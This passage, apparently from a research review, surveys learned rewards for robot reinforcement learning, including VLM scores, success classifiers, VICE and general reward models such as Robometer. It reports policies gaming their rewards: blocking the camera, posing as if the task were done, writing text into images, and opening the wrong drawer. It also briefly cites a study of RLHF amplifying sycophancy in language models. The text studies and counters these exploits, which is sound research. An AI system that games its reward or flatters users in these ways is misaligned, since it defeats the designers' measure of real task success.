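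Adeniji and colleagues plotted the ZeST reward and two alternatives along expert episodes and found all three too noisy to teach a task directly. They therefore used VLM rewards, mostly from a model called R3M, only to encourage exploration before training on the simulator's own reward. This keeps errors in the VLM reward out of the final objective. One comparison casts doubt on how much the text contributed. Without a separate exploration bonus, pretraining on snippets of Shakespeare prepared the robot to pick up a cup about as well as pretraining on relevant instructions, though relevant instructions did better with the bonus.

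### Posing as if the task were done

In *FuRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained simulated robot arms from the Meta-world benchmark using only a VLM's raw similarity score as the reward. In a door-opening task, the gripper moved to where it would be after opening the door, but never touched the handle. In a window-closing task, it stopped near the window. The researchers call such rewards "fuzzy" because they capture roughly what the task involves but not the details.

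Subtracting the first frame would not reliably prevent this, because the gripper's movement is itself a change towards the finished scene. Fu and colleagues instead retrain part of the score. They leave the VLM unchanged and add a small network after its image encoder and another after its text encoder. For a frame o⁺ from a successful attempt and a frame o⁻ from a failed one, training minimises

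max(0, r(o⁻) − r(o⁺) + δ),

where δ is the margin by which the successful frame should win. If the failed frame scores 0.25, the successful one 0.22 and δ is 0.1, the loss is 0.13. The same formula teaches the networks to score later frames of a successful attempt above earlier ones.

This training needs at least one success, which a policy stuck beside the door may never produce. Until a success occurs, the networks learn to rank frames by their similarity to a goal image. A second policy, trained only on the simulator's success signal, takes turns controlling the arm and can move it away from where the first policy got stuck.

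Average success rates over ten tasks were:

| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| VLM score alone | 0% |
| VLM score with goal-baseline regularisation | 0% |
| Success signal alone | 37% |
| Success signal and raw VLM score | 28% |
| The same, with two policies taking turns | 54% |
| Full FuRL, without a goal image | 70% |
| Full FuRL | 76% |

Adding the raw score made the robot perform worse than it did without a VLM, and goal-baseline regularisation did not fix this. On the door task, success fell from 50% to 0% with the raw score and rose to 100% with FuRL. But FuRL depends on the simulator's success signal, so it can't fix an image-based reward when that is the only reward available. No method solved the two tasks that involve picking up an object and then placing or inserting it.

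### CLIP against generative models

Generative VLMs, which answer in text, can judge an image in more detail than a single similarity score allows. *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two images was closer to a goal, using 100 pairs for each of ten tasks. Averaged over the tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 82% of the time and CLIP 51%, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Gemma-3 12B, a smaller generative model, also averaged 51%, so generating text doesn't by itself make a model more accurate. All of these models are now well behind the best available.

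For opening a drawer, CLIP gave the correct image the higher score in only 7% of pairs, which is far worse than guessing and can't be seen from its average. Training on such a reward pushes the policy away from the goal.

Chen and colleagues also trained policies on several rewards. Policies trained with CLIP rewards succeeded 100% of the time on three of the ten tasks, 33% on opening the drawer and 2% on hunting a cow in Minecraft. An earlier method, RL-VLM-F, trains a reward model on a generative VLM's choices between images. It reached 100% on all six tasks outside Minecraft and 29% on the cow hunt. The paper's own method, which adds a reward for progress between frames, reached 52% on the cow hunt. These figures come from the best checkpoint in each of three runs, with five test episodes per checkpoint, so small differences mean little.

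Such comparisons can also understate CLIP's performance. When *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) repeated experiments from the RL-VLM-F paper, CLIP did better than originally reported, and RL-VLM-F did worse on a task with a football.

*Reward-Zero* (2026) found that CLIP worked better than a generative model, but the generative model only captioned each image instead of judging progress directly. The test covered 18 transitions from six episodes. CLIP's signal was noisier when objects were small or partly hidden.

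CLIP's clearest advantage there was speed. It took about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with 2 seconds for a caption. At those rates, scoring a million images one after another would take under an hour and a half with CLIP and 23 days with captions. Training a small reward model on a generative VLM's choices, as Chen and colleagues do, avoids most of that computing time. But the small model can learn the VLM's mistakes, such as the depth errors in the FetchReach study, so its rewards may still be wrong.

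### Written words

Words that appear in an image can mislead both kinds of model. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a test of 99 VLMs in which misleading text lowered recognition accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. That test involved no rewards, but in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), LLaVA, a generative VLM, rewarded an image generator for drawing the requested number of animals, and the generator learned to write the number instead. One picture showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas".

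Competing prompts might make this exploit stronger. If the other prompts name other numbers, a written "six" raises the similarity to the correct prompt more than to the others, and the softmax rewards that difference. Subtracting the first frame would cancel the effect of a sign that is in view throughout the episode, but a robot could still increase its reward by turning its camera towards a sign that names the goal.

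## Success classifiers and images they were not trained on

A text prompt spares the designer from collecting pictures of the task, but the score then depends on what a general model happened to learn. A success classifier learns from pictures of the task itself. Someone photographs the finished task, such as a mug on a coaster, as well as various failures, and labels each picture 1 or 0. The classifier g then learns from these labels by minimising

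L = −Σ [yₙ log g(oₙ) + (1 − yₙ) log(1 − g(oₙ))],

where oₙ is a picture and yₙ is its label. For a new image o, the usual reward log g(o) is about −4.6 when the classifier gives success a 1% chance, −0.7 at 50% and −0.01 at 99%.

### How the policy leaves the training set

The loss measures g's errors only on the training images, so its output for other images may be wrong. The policy starts with mostly random movements, some of which happen to produce images with slightly higher scores. Each update makes those movements more common, and small variations on them raise the score further, whether or not the mug is any closer to the coaster. After many updates, the camera images may look like nothing in the training set. If the classifier wrongly gives them a high score, the policy keeps producing them, because nobody compares the score with what the robot did.

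A policy can learn to exploit a success classifier that rarely makes mistakes. Suppose the classifier wrongly passes 1 in 1,000 unfamiliar images. A test on 100 random unfamiliar images would find no mistakes about nine times out of ten. But a training run that produces 25,000 such images would contain about 25 false successes, and the policy would learn to repeat the movements that led to them.

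Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, give examples of such mistakes. They trained reward models on simulated images labelled with the true reward. These models predict an amount of reward instead of a probability of success, but policies can exploit them in the same way as success classifiers. A two-legged walker held a walking pose without moving. A robot arm that had to lift an object still received a high reward after dropping it, because the gripper was out of the camera's view. An arm that had to stack two cubes blocked the camera's view of all the objects.

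These exploits occurred even though the training images came from policies at every stage of learning, from random to expert. Training several reward models separately and using the lowest prediction helped the walker at first, but its performance later fell as it reached images for which none of the models was reliable.

### Adding the policy's images as failures

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, introduced the main remedy, known as VICE. The designer supplies only examples of success. Training then repeats three steps:

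1. Run the policy and label everything it visits as a failure.
2. Retrain the classifier to separate these failures from the examples of success.
3. Update the policy with the new classifier's scores.

Suppose a robot learns to block the camera, and the classifier gives the blocked images a score of 0.95. In the next round, those images carry the failure label, and retraining might lower their score to 0.05. The reward for blocking the camera then falls from −0.05 to −3.0, which pushes the policy toward other behavior. The designer does not have to foresee the exploit, because running the policy produces the missing failure examples.

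Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a classifier trained once, on examples of success and states visited by a random policy. They also trained policies on the simulator's own success signal. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five runs, for the versions that reward success at every step:

| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a point through a maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
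| Push an object with a robot arm | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Walk to a goal on four legs | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |

With the fixed classifier, the walker hardly got closer to its goal than the 3 m at which it started. Its classifier received joint angles and coordinates, while those in the other two tasks received images. VICE did better than training on the true success signal on two tasks, probably because that signal gives no guidance until the agent first reaches the goal. The comparison doesn't show how much of the fixed classifier's failure was due to exploitation, since it reports distances but not the classifier's scores. A fixed classifier can also fail by giving every early attempt the same low score.

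VICE needed 1,000 success images for the maze and 10,000 for the pushing task, which is a lot to collect with a real robot.

### The parallel with generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The discriminator learns to tell generated images from real photographs, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for real ones. In VICE, the policy acts as the generator, the classifier as the discriminator, and the examples of success as the real photographs.

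This raises a problem once the policy begins to succeed, because VICE labels its successes as failures too. Suppose the classifier trains on equal numbers of success examples and policy images. The best possible classifier then gives an image o the score

D(o) = p₊(o) / (p₊(o) + p_π(o)),

where p₊(o) is how often the image occurs among the success examples and p_π(o) is how often the policy produces it. If all successes look alike and make up a share q of the policy's images, a success scores 1/(1 + q). That is 0.91 when 10% of the policy's images show success, 0.67 at 50%, and 0.5 at 100%. Failures never occur among the success examples, so their score stays near zero. The wrong labels therefore lower the reward for success without making failure more attractive.

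VICE also includes the policy's own probabilities in the discriminator:

The discriminator is D(o, a) = p(o, a) / (p(o, a) + π(a|o)), and the reward is log D − log(1 − D) = log p(o, a) − log π(a|o).

Here π(a|o) is the probability that the policy chooses action a, and p is the part that the network learns. If the policy often chooses a successful action, π rises and D falls, so p can stay high. This correction is approximate because it accounts for how often the policy chooses each action in a given situation, but not for how often the policy reaches that situation. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that this omission biases the failure examples.

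The calculation above also assumes that the classifier can't distinguish the policy's successes from the designer's. If the designer took all the success photographs in the morning and the robot trains in the afternoon, the classifier may be able to tell the two sets of images apart by their shadows alone. It can then score the robot's real successes near zero, so the policy loses its reward for doing the task.

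Xu and Denil observed this kind of overfitting in a related method that uses whole expert demonstrations instead of success photographs. As their simulated arm got better at lifting the object, the classifier kept accepting the demonstrations it had trained on but accepted fewer and fewer of those it had not, because it was learning to recognise particular recordings instead of success.

### Treating attempts as unlabelled

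Xu and Denil's remedy is to treat the policy's images as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. Let η be the assumed share of successes in this mixture. Let L_u be the classifier's average loss if every image in the mixture counts as a failure, and L_s its average loss if the known successes count as failures. The part of the loss due to real failures is then

L_u − η L_s.

Suppose 40% of the attempts succeed, and the loss for classifying an image as a failure is 2.0 if it shows a success and 0.1 if it shows a failure. The average loss over all attempts is 0.4 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.86. Subtracting 0.4 × 2.0 leaves 0.06, which comes entirely from the failures, so the policy's successes no longer push the score for success down. A limit stops the estimate from falling far below zero, which could otherwise happen when a large network memorises its examples.

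In the lifting task with η = 0.5, the classifier accepted all the demonstrations it had not trained on, throughout training, and the policy nearly matched the expert's performance. The classifier rejected successes when η was too low and accepted failures when η was too high. The correct value of η rises as the policy improves, but Xu and Denil kept it fixed. They chose the value by trial and error, which is harder to do outside a simulator.

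They used the same method to detect unfamiliar images. A second classifier learns to recognise images like those the reward model was trained on, and the system sets the reward to zero for all others. In the lifting example, this removed the reward as soon as the gripper left the camera's view. Policies trained this way lifted the object about as well as those trained on the true reward. The method requires rewards that are never negative. With log g(o), zero is the highest possible reward, so unfamiliar images would need a low reward instead.

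### When the classifier gives no guidance

A retrained classifier can also fail to reward partial progress. Early in training, none of the policy's images shows success, so the classifier can separate them perfectly from the success examples and score them all near zero. Pushing the mug halfway to the coaster then earns hardly more than leaving it alone. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this in a simple maze. Common ways to make a classifier's scores less extreme, such as ending its training early, gave high rewards in the wrong places.

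MURAL instead asks how easily each label would fit. For every image, it considers one classifier trained with that image added as a success and another with it added as a failure. If p₁ is the first classifier's probability of success and p₀ is the second one's probability of failure, the reward is

r = p₁ / (p₁ + p₀).

A classifier that learns about each image separately has n failure labels for an image that the policy has visited n times. Adding one success label gives p₁ = 1/(n + 1), and adding another failure label instead gives p₀ = 1, so the reward is 1/(n + 2). The reward is 0.5 for a new image and 0.01 for one that the policy has visited 98 times.

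Under this rule, blocking the camera would earn a reward at first, but a smaller one each time. A real network also generalises between similar images, so new images that resemble success earn more reward than other new images. Training two classifiers for every image would take far too long, so Li and colleagues train a network to approximate the result quickly.

### Asking a person about the highest score

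Singh and colleagues reduced the number of success examples by having the robot request labels. At fixed intervals, the system selects the image with the highest score since the last query, and a person labels whether it shows success. The system then adds the labelled image to the training set and updates the classifier.

The researchers found that a more common strategy, asking about images the classifier is unsure of, worked poorly. An image with a score of 0.5 may be more informative about the boundary between success and failure, but training pushes the policy toward images with scores near 1, where false positives do the most damage.

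These queries can replace VICE or be combined with it. In the combined method, a "yes" adds the image to the success examples, while a "no" changes nothing because VICE already counts every image from the policy as a failure. The added images probably also make the classifier harder to mislead with shadows and similar details, because they come from the robot's own attempts. The combined method takes its failure examples from everything the robot has recorded so far, so it needs far less new experience than the original VICE.

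The researchers trained a real robot arm on three tasks, with 80 success images for each. The last four columns give success rates over ten trials:

| Task | Queries | Training time | Fixed classifier | Queries alone | VICE alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 1.5 hours | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 4 hours | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
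| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 3 hours | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The person labelled fewer than 1 in 200 of the images. Ten trials are too few to measure success rates precisely, and in simulation, results varied a lot between runs with either queries alone or VICE alone. Combining the two also worked better in simulation, which makes its advantage more convincing. Starting with only ten success images, the combined method opened a simulated cabinet door nearly 100% of the time across five runs.

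The researchers also smoothed the classifier by training it on blends of two images. A blend of 70% success image and 30% failure image gets the label 0.7, which helps the score rise gradually instead of jumping from 0 to 1.

### Classifiers in current robot systems

*SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents a software package for training real robot arms. Users can write the reward by hand, train a fixed classifier or use VICE, which the researchers recommend as protection against images that fool the classifier. However, none of the paper's three main tasks used VICE. The reward for inserting a part into a circuit board came from the arm's position, and the rewards for routing a cable and moving an object between bins came from fixed classifiers.

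The policies succeeded in all 100 trials of each task, after 20 to 105 minutes of training. These results show that a fixed classifier can be good enough, but they do not show that VICE works. The robots started with 20 human demonstrations per task, which supplied half of the data in every update. A fixed classifier may have been enough because these demonstrations kept the policies close to images that it could judge correctly, but the paper does not test that explanation.

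HIL-SERL, the successor to SERL, also uses fixed classifiers, which take cropped images as input. Luo and colleagues typically collect 200 success images and 1,000 failure images by steering the robot through the task about ten times and pressing a button when it succeeds. This takes around five minutes. For some tasks, they then record more failures that the classifier labeled as successes and more successes that it missed, and add them to the training data with the correct labels.

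Like VICE, this method trains the classifier on failures that it would otherwise score highly. It never labels a success as a failure, as VICE can, but it covers only the mistakes that someone has noticed.

The classifiers reached 95% to 99% accuracy, but with five failures for every success, labeling every image a failure would already be 83% accurate. If a classifier wrongly passed 5% of failure images, a failed attempt of 100 steps would contain five false successes on average. The policies nevertheless learned their tasks. People supervised the training, and a person watching the robot can notice when it earns reward for a failure. For one task, knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, a person judged every attempt, so there was no classifier to exploit.

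### Yes-or-no verdicts from a VLM

A VLM can judge success without being trained on images of the task. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL judged the nut-assembly policy that earned more and more reward without ever completing its task. The VLM received five frames and the instruction "Pick up a nut and place it onto a peg", and had to output 1 or 0.

In expert demonstrations of this task, the VLM classified 5.3% of clips as successes when the nut was not yet on the peg, but only 0.6% when it was. By Rad and colleagues' criterion, this reward would have been harmful even if no policy had learned to exploit its errors.

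The paper's remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the VLM unchanged and rewrites the instruction before policy training starts. In simulation it uses three demonstrations, cut off at every possible point to make many short clips, each labelled as finished or unfinished. A second VLM receives the current instruction, its error rates, one labelled demonstration and five misjudged clips, and proposes a new instruction. The system keeps the proposal if it improves

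score = (share of unfinished clips rejected) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips passed).

It repeats this 100 times in each of ten separate runs, then chooses the best instruction. Because the weight is small, false positives lower the score far more than missed successes do. An instruction that always leads to the answer 0 scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, while one that passes every finished clip but also 1.1% of the unfinished ones scores 0.999. It needs many runs because a run that reaches an "always 0" instruction rarely recovers.

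The paper reports the following pass rates before and after tuning:

| Task | Finished clips passed | Unfinished clips passed |
|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its container | 100% → 68.8% | 26.1% → 0% |
| Put a nut on a peg | 0.6% → 14.9% | 5.3% → 0% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 41.3% | 0% → 0% |
| Fit a square nut on a square peg | 33.3% → 6.7% | 1.4% → 0% |

With the original instruction for the can, the VLM often reported success while the robot was still picking it up. The new instruction requires the can to be fully inside its compartment and the gripper to have let go.

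The square nut is the most informative case. Tuning the instruction reduced the VLM's false-positive rate from 1.4% to zero, but the VLM then missed most of the successes it had previously recognised. If its errors were random, this would make it a worse reward model, because the gap between its pass rates on successes and failures shrank from 32 to 7 percentage points. Yet policies trained with the new instruction did better. We would expect this if policies learn to exploit false positives, though pass rates on clips from three demonstrations are only a rough guide to what happens during training.

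In the main experiments, the VLM judged each attempt once, at the end. On four simulated tasks from the Meta-world benchmark, tuning raised success rates by up to 40%. Policies trained on the true reward peaked at about 60% to 80% success, and on the task of pushing a mug under a coffee machine, policies trained with the tuned instruction came close to that level. A larger VLM with 32 billion parameters was no better as a judge. RoboReward, which was trained on robot videos, did not produce useful policies in these simulations, possibly because most of its training videos showed real robots.

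The researchers also trained a real robot to put a lid on a pot, using ten demonstrations to tune the instruction. After about 100 attempts, its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction and similar to that of a robot trained on a hand-written success check.

The demonstrations contain only successful attempts, so every "failure" used for tuning comes from a successful attempt before the task is complete. None shows a robot that drops the nut beside the peg or blocks the camera. A false-positive rate of zero on these clips is therefore weak evidence that the VLM will reject the odd failures a policy may discover. Some of the tuned instructions also describe the scene wrongly, such as one that calls a blue stick red, because that wording happened to work well with the VLM. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* warns that an instruction may fit the demonstrations too closely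 and fail if the scene looks different during training. Since the instruction stays fixed, a policy that finds a new false positive can keep exploiting it until someone adds clips of that failure and tunes the instruction again.

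## Acting on the wrong object while the score rises

In a wrong-object failure, a policy earns an undeserved reward by performing the right action on the wrong object, such as opening the drawer above the one named in the instruction. The last frame shows a robot beside an open drawer, as it would after a success, so a filter for unfamiliar images would probably let it pass. A second camera would show the same open drawer.

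### Two reward models for robot tasks in general

RoboReward and Robometer, both released in 2026, are meant to score any robot task from a video and an instruction. Both were made by fine-tuning versions of the open VLM Qwen3-VL on recordings of many different robots.

RoboReward grades a whole attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (every requirement met). Public robot recordings mostly show successes, so Lee and Wagenmaker made failures from them by cutting some videos short and changing the instruction for others. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove becomes a failure if the instruction is "clean the pot on the stove". Under their grading rules, an attempt gets a 1 when the robot handles the wrong object. Without these artificial failures, the smaller model's average error on their benchmark rose from 0.85 to 1.45 grades.

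In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on over a million recordings of 21 kinds of robot. The model, Robometer, estimates progress on a task and compares videos. To tie both abilities to the instruction, they paired recordings of different tasks, kept only one of the two instructions, and set the correct progress for the other recording to zero. On such pairs from scenes outside the training data, Robometer chose the video that matched the instruction 97.6% of the time.

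The same paper reports wrong-object errors by the smaller RoboReward model. A robot arm had to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. Reinforcement learning adjusted a policy that initially succeeded in 20% of attempts, using the reward model to detect when an attempt had succeeded. RoboReward's success verdicts were right 6 times and wrong 45 times, often because the robot had handled some other object. Robometer's were right all 18 times. After roughly 40 minutes of training, the success rate was 55% with RoboReward and 85% with Robometer.

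The policy trained with RoboReward improved even though almost nine in ten success verdicts were false. These counts come from one task, and each success rate comes from 20 trials. The bowl also looks different from the other objects on the table, so the task is easier for a reward model than telling apart two drawers of the same cabinet.

### The drawer experiment

In *CriticHack*, Luo and colleagues told a simulated robot arm to "open the middle drawer" when the drawer above it was already partly open. A rollout succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. A failed rollout is a wrong-object failure if the upper drawer ends more than 20 mm further open than it began. The remaining failures are "other failures", and in most of them the robot makes little progress.

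A diffusion policy controls the robot. It starts with random noise and turns it into a short sequence of movements through several small corrections, each based on the current camera images. The initial policy, trained only on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of rollouts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

The researchers fine-tuned the policy with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. A training run had 40 rounds of 126 rollouts, and each rollout earned a single reward at its end. With Robometer, this reward was the estimated probability of success at the last of eight frames. Control runs used the true reward, which was the middle drawer's final opening divided by 54 mm and capped at 1. The table shows how the outcomes changed on 512 test rollouts, in percentage points with 95% intervals:

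| Reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 3 | +5.9 ± 4.7 | +11.6 ± 3.8 |
| True reward | 5 | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 |

Every Robometer run added more wrong-object failures than any run on the true reward, and three more runs per reward again showed a clear gap. Learning to open the middle drawer evidently does not require opening the upper one more often. Three runs with Robometer's published recipe, which ends an episode once the model detects success, also raised the wrong-object failure rate by 11.1 points.

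These figures leave out rollouts in which the robot opens both drawers, because those count as successes. The share of all rollouts that opened the upper drawer by more than 20 mm rose by 15.7 points with Robometer and 5.0 with the true reward.

The effect was smaller when training started from a second policy, which had already trained on learned rewards and faced a different drawer layout. Robometer raised its success rate by 8.4 points and its wrong-object failures by 3.8. In the same test scenes before and after five such runs, 302 failures of other kinds became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, while 50 wrong-object failures became successes. Wrong-object failures therefore rose because the robot learned to open more drawers, including some wrong ones, and not because it switched from right drawers to wrong ones.

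The researchers then ran the policies, without further training, on a real robot arm in front of a cabinet built to match the simulated one. The initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of 120 trials. The rate was 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the true reward, a difference of 14.2 points (interval 4.2 to 25.0). Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer, but that is within the margin of error.

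### How a good average hides the error

A common measure of a reward model is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Robometer reached 0.850 on the first initial policy's 512 rollouts, which looks good.

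Those rollouts contained 88 successes, 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures. Let S, W and N stand for the three groups. Every comparison pairs a success with a failure from either W or N, so the overall figure is a weighted average:

A = λ·A(S,W) + (1 − λ)·A(S,N), with λ = |W| / (|W| + |N|).

Wrong-object failures made up 72 of the 424 failures, so λ is 0.17. Robometer separated successes from other failures with an AUROC of .914, but from wrong-object failures with an AUROC of only .539, barely better than guessing. The weighted average over all failures is 0.17 × .539 + 0.83 × .914 = .850.

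The weights make the overall AUROC almost useless for detecting this error. If Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, A(S,W) would have been zero and the overall AUROC would still have been .76. This partly happened in the rollouts collected in the study of the second initial policy. The AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures was .372, so rollouts with the wrong drawer usually scored higher than successes, yet the overall AUROC was .813. Of the 16 highest-scoring rollouts, 13 were wrong-object failures.

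The drawer experiment qualifies Lee and Wagenmaker's claim that a reward model's accuracy on recordings is a good guide to its usefulness. They found a correlation of .83 between that accuracy and the success rate of policies trained on the reward model. But success rates rose in the drawer experiment too, and a correlation with success cannot reveal a second outcome that rises alongside it. In Lee and Wagenmaker's own drawer test on a real robot, training on RoboReward raised success from 10% to 80%, but the drawer was a small box with one handle, so the robot had no wrong drawer to open.

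### Recognising the action but not the object

To find out whether Robometer's score depends on which drawer the instruction names, Luo and colleagues rescored 3,584 recorded rollouts with different instructions. The mean scores were:

| Instruction | Middle drawer opened (success) | Upper drawer opened (wrong-object failure) |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | .679 | .619 |
| Open the top drawer | .747 | .602 |
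| Pick up the cup | .012 | .017 |

Asking for a cup brings every score close to zero (last row), so the instruction does affect the scores. But when the instruction names the top drawer, rollouts that opened the middle drawer still score higher than those that opened the top one. Robometer's scores reflect the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction names. RoboReward has the same problem. Under "open the top drawer", it gave an average grade of 4.91 to rollouts that opened the middle drawer and 4.83 to those that opened the top one.

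Competing prompts, which can help CLIP-style rewards, fail here for this reason. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" gives −.068 for successes and +.017 for wrong-object failures, so the difference favours the wrong drawer.

Robometer's training data may explain the error. Its mismatched videos came from other tasks, and a model can usually reject a pouring video for a stacking instruction without identifying any particular object. The researchers recommend adding failures in which a robot performs the same action on another object in the scene.

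Newer models still have this problem. In *RoboValue* (2026), a benchmark that changes one part of the instruction at a time, almost all the general VLMs made errors when the named object changed. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) examined a related mistake, putting an object in the wrong place. In 54 cases, task completion fell after such a placement. General VLMs detected between 0% and 35% of these falls, depending on the model and on how the researchers presented the frames. Models trained for robot rewards, including Robometer, detected more, but none detected more than half. As with the drawers, models could rank attempts well overall and still miss this kind of failure. The best general VLM, GPT-6.1 Sol, identified the most complete attempt in 85% of tasks, where a random choice would be right in 44%.

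### Which outcomes training makes more common

The reward models scored wrong-object failures no higher than successes on the first initial policy's rollouts, so it may seem odd that training on them produced more. The formula for training with a KL penalty explains it. Such training maximises

E[r] − β·KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(τ) · [r(τ) − β log(π(τ)/π₀(τ))],

where π₀ is the initial policy and β the strength of the penalty, as before. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one rollout to another gains nothing. This requires r(τ) − β log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) to have the same value for every rollout, which is why π(τ) is proportional to π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β). Training thus multiplies each rollout's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Adding up the rollouts with a given outcome c gives that outcome's new share:

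p(c) = p₀(c) · M(c)/M,

where p₀(c) is the outcome's original share, M(c) is the average of exp(r/β) over the initial policy's rollouts with that outcome, and M is the average over all its rollouts. If the penalty is strong, r/β is small and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The share then becomes approximately

p(c) ≈ p₀(c) · [1 + (r̄(c) − r̄)/β],

where r̄(c) is the outcome's mean reward and r̄ is the mean over all rollouts.

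An outcome therefore becomes more common if its mean reward is above the overall mean, even if success scores higher. On the drawer task, Robometer's mean score was .64 for successes and .61 for wrong-object failures. The overall mean was only .32, because the many other failures averaged about .18. Opening the right drawer and opening the wrong one both scored far above the mean, so both should become more common.

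The following calculation is an illustration. It gives every rollout the mean score of its outcome and sets 1/β to 2:

| Outcome | Share before | Mean score r | exp(2r) | Share × exp(2r) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | .64 | 3.60 | 0.62 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | .61 | 3.39 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | .18 | 1.43 | 0.98 | 47% |

The value 2 is arbitrary, and real scores vary a lot within each outcome. Luo and colleagues instead reweighted the 512 individual scores, choosing β so that the mean reward rose by as much as it had in training. This predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2 points. Over eight training runs, the actual increases averaged 10.0 and 10.2 points. Reweighting can only make existing rollouts more or less common, while fine-tuning also creates new behaviour, which may be why the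 prediction for wrong-object failures was too low.

### When stronger training reduces success

The rule about means holds only while training stays close to the initial policy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives the same condition for language models that learn to agree with their users, and shows how rare high scores can make the rule fail. Suppose successes always score .70, while wrong-object failures score .30 in 95% of cases and .95 in the other 5%. The failures' mean is .33, less than half that of successes. But as β falls, exp(r/β) grows fastest for the highest scores. Once 1/β exceeds about 12, the few failures that score .95 raise the failures' average exp(r/β) above that of successes, and wrong-object failures then grow at the expense of successes.

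The drawer task reached this stage in a restricted version of the experiment, where the diffusion network stayed fixed and training only chose which of 24 preset noise inputs to feed it. In one run using Robometer's score, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 rollouts while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. Anyone tracking the success rate would notice the problem here, but not in the earlier stage, when successes and wrong-object failures both rise.

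The restricted version also allowed a closer test of the formula, because the best possible choice among 24 inputs can be calculated directly. Over 26 combinations of task, reward model, training run and decoy object, the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of .89. In the five drawer runs that used Robometer, the gap between the wrong-object mean and the overall mean correlated at .80 with the measured change, compared with .10 for the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures, but five runs are too few to trust either figure much.

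### What a wrong-object rollout competes with

On the drawer task, a policy that opens the wrong drawer more often has less opportunity to do anything else, so the overall mean is the right comparison. This is not true of every task. In a second task, the robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, and a decoy that is either blue or almost the same red sits beside the cube. A wrong-object failure here means that the robot stacks the decoy.

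The initial policy chooses a cube mostly by its position. If the researchers swap the two cubes, the robot usually reaches for the same place and stacks the other cube. To stack the decoy more often, it therefore has to stack the target less often. Which cube training favors depends on whether decoy stacks or target stacks have the higher mean score.

With the near-red decoy, Robometer's mean scores for the initial policy's stacks were:

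| Cube stacked | From the first position | From the second position |
|---|---|---|
| Target | .55 | .73 |
| Near-red decoy | .52 | .67 |

Robometer scores a stack higher when the cube comes from the second position, whether that cube is the target or the decoy. With the target in the first position and the decoy in the second, stacking the decoy scores .67 and stacking the target scores .55, so training should favour the decoy. With the cubes swapped, the target scores .73 and the decoy .52, so training should favour the target. Luo and colleagues made both predictions before training. Training on Robometer's reward raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69% of rollouts in the first arrangement. In the second, it reduced them from 18% to zero, and task success reached 88%. Training on the true reward eliminated wrong-object stacks in both arrangements.

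In a third arrangement, the target stayed in the first position, but the policy trained with both decoys, blue in some rollouts and near-red in others. Robometer gave stacks of the blue cube low scores, .17 on average from the second position. Averaged over both decoys, reaching for the target's position therefore earned more reward. Since the policy chooses much the same position with either decoy, the researchers predicted that it would also stop stacking the near-red one. It did, and wrong-object stacks again fell from 18% to zero. Training with the blue decoy thus also stopped the policy from stacking the near-red one, which Robometer often failed to recognise as wrong, but this depended on the policy choosing by position.

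Comparing with the overall mean would have given a wrong prediction for the swapped cubes. Decoy stacks scored .52 there, above the mean of .34, yet they disappeared. Choosing the comparison therefore requires studying the initial policy's behaviour first.

It would also be hard to guess from appearance alone which decoy a policy will act on. The restricted experiments included LIV, which scores how well the last frame matches the instruction. All four stacking runs with LIV produced more stacks of the blue cube, although it looks nothing like the red target, and none produced clearly more stacks of the near-red cube. With Robometer, two of five runs produced more near-red stacks and none produced more blue ones.

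### A check before training

Because the rule needs only the initial policy's rollouts, the researchers turned it into a test that a designer can run before training:

1. Run the initial policy once on the evaluation scenes.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the rollouts they compete with.

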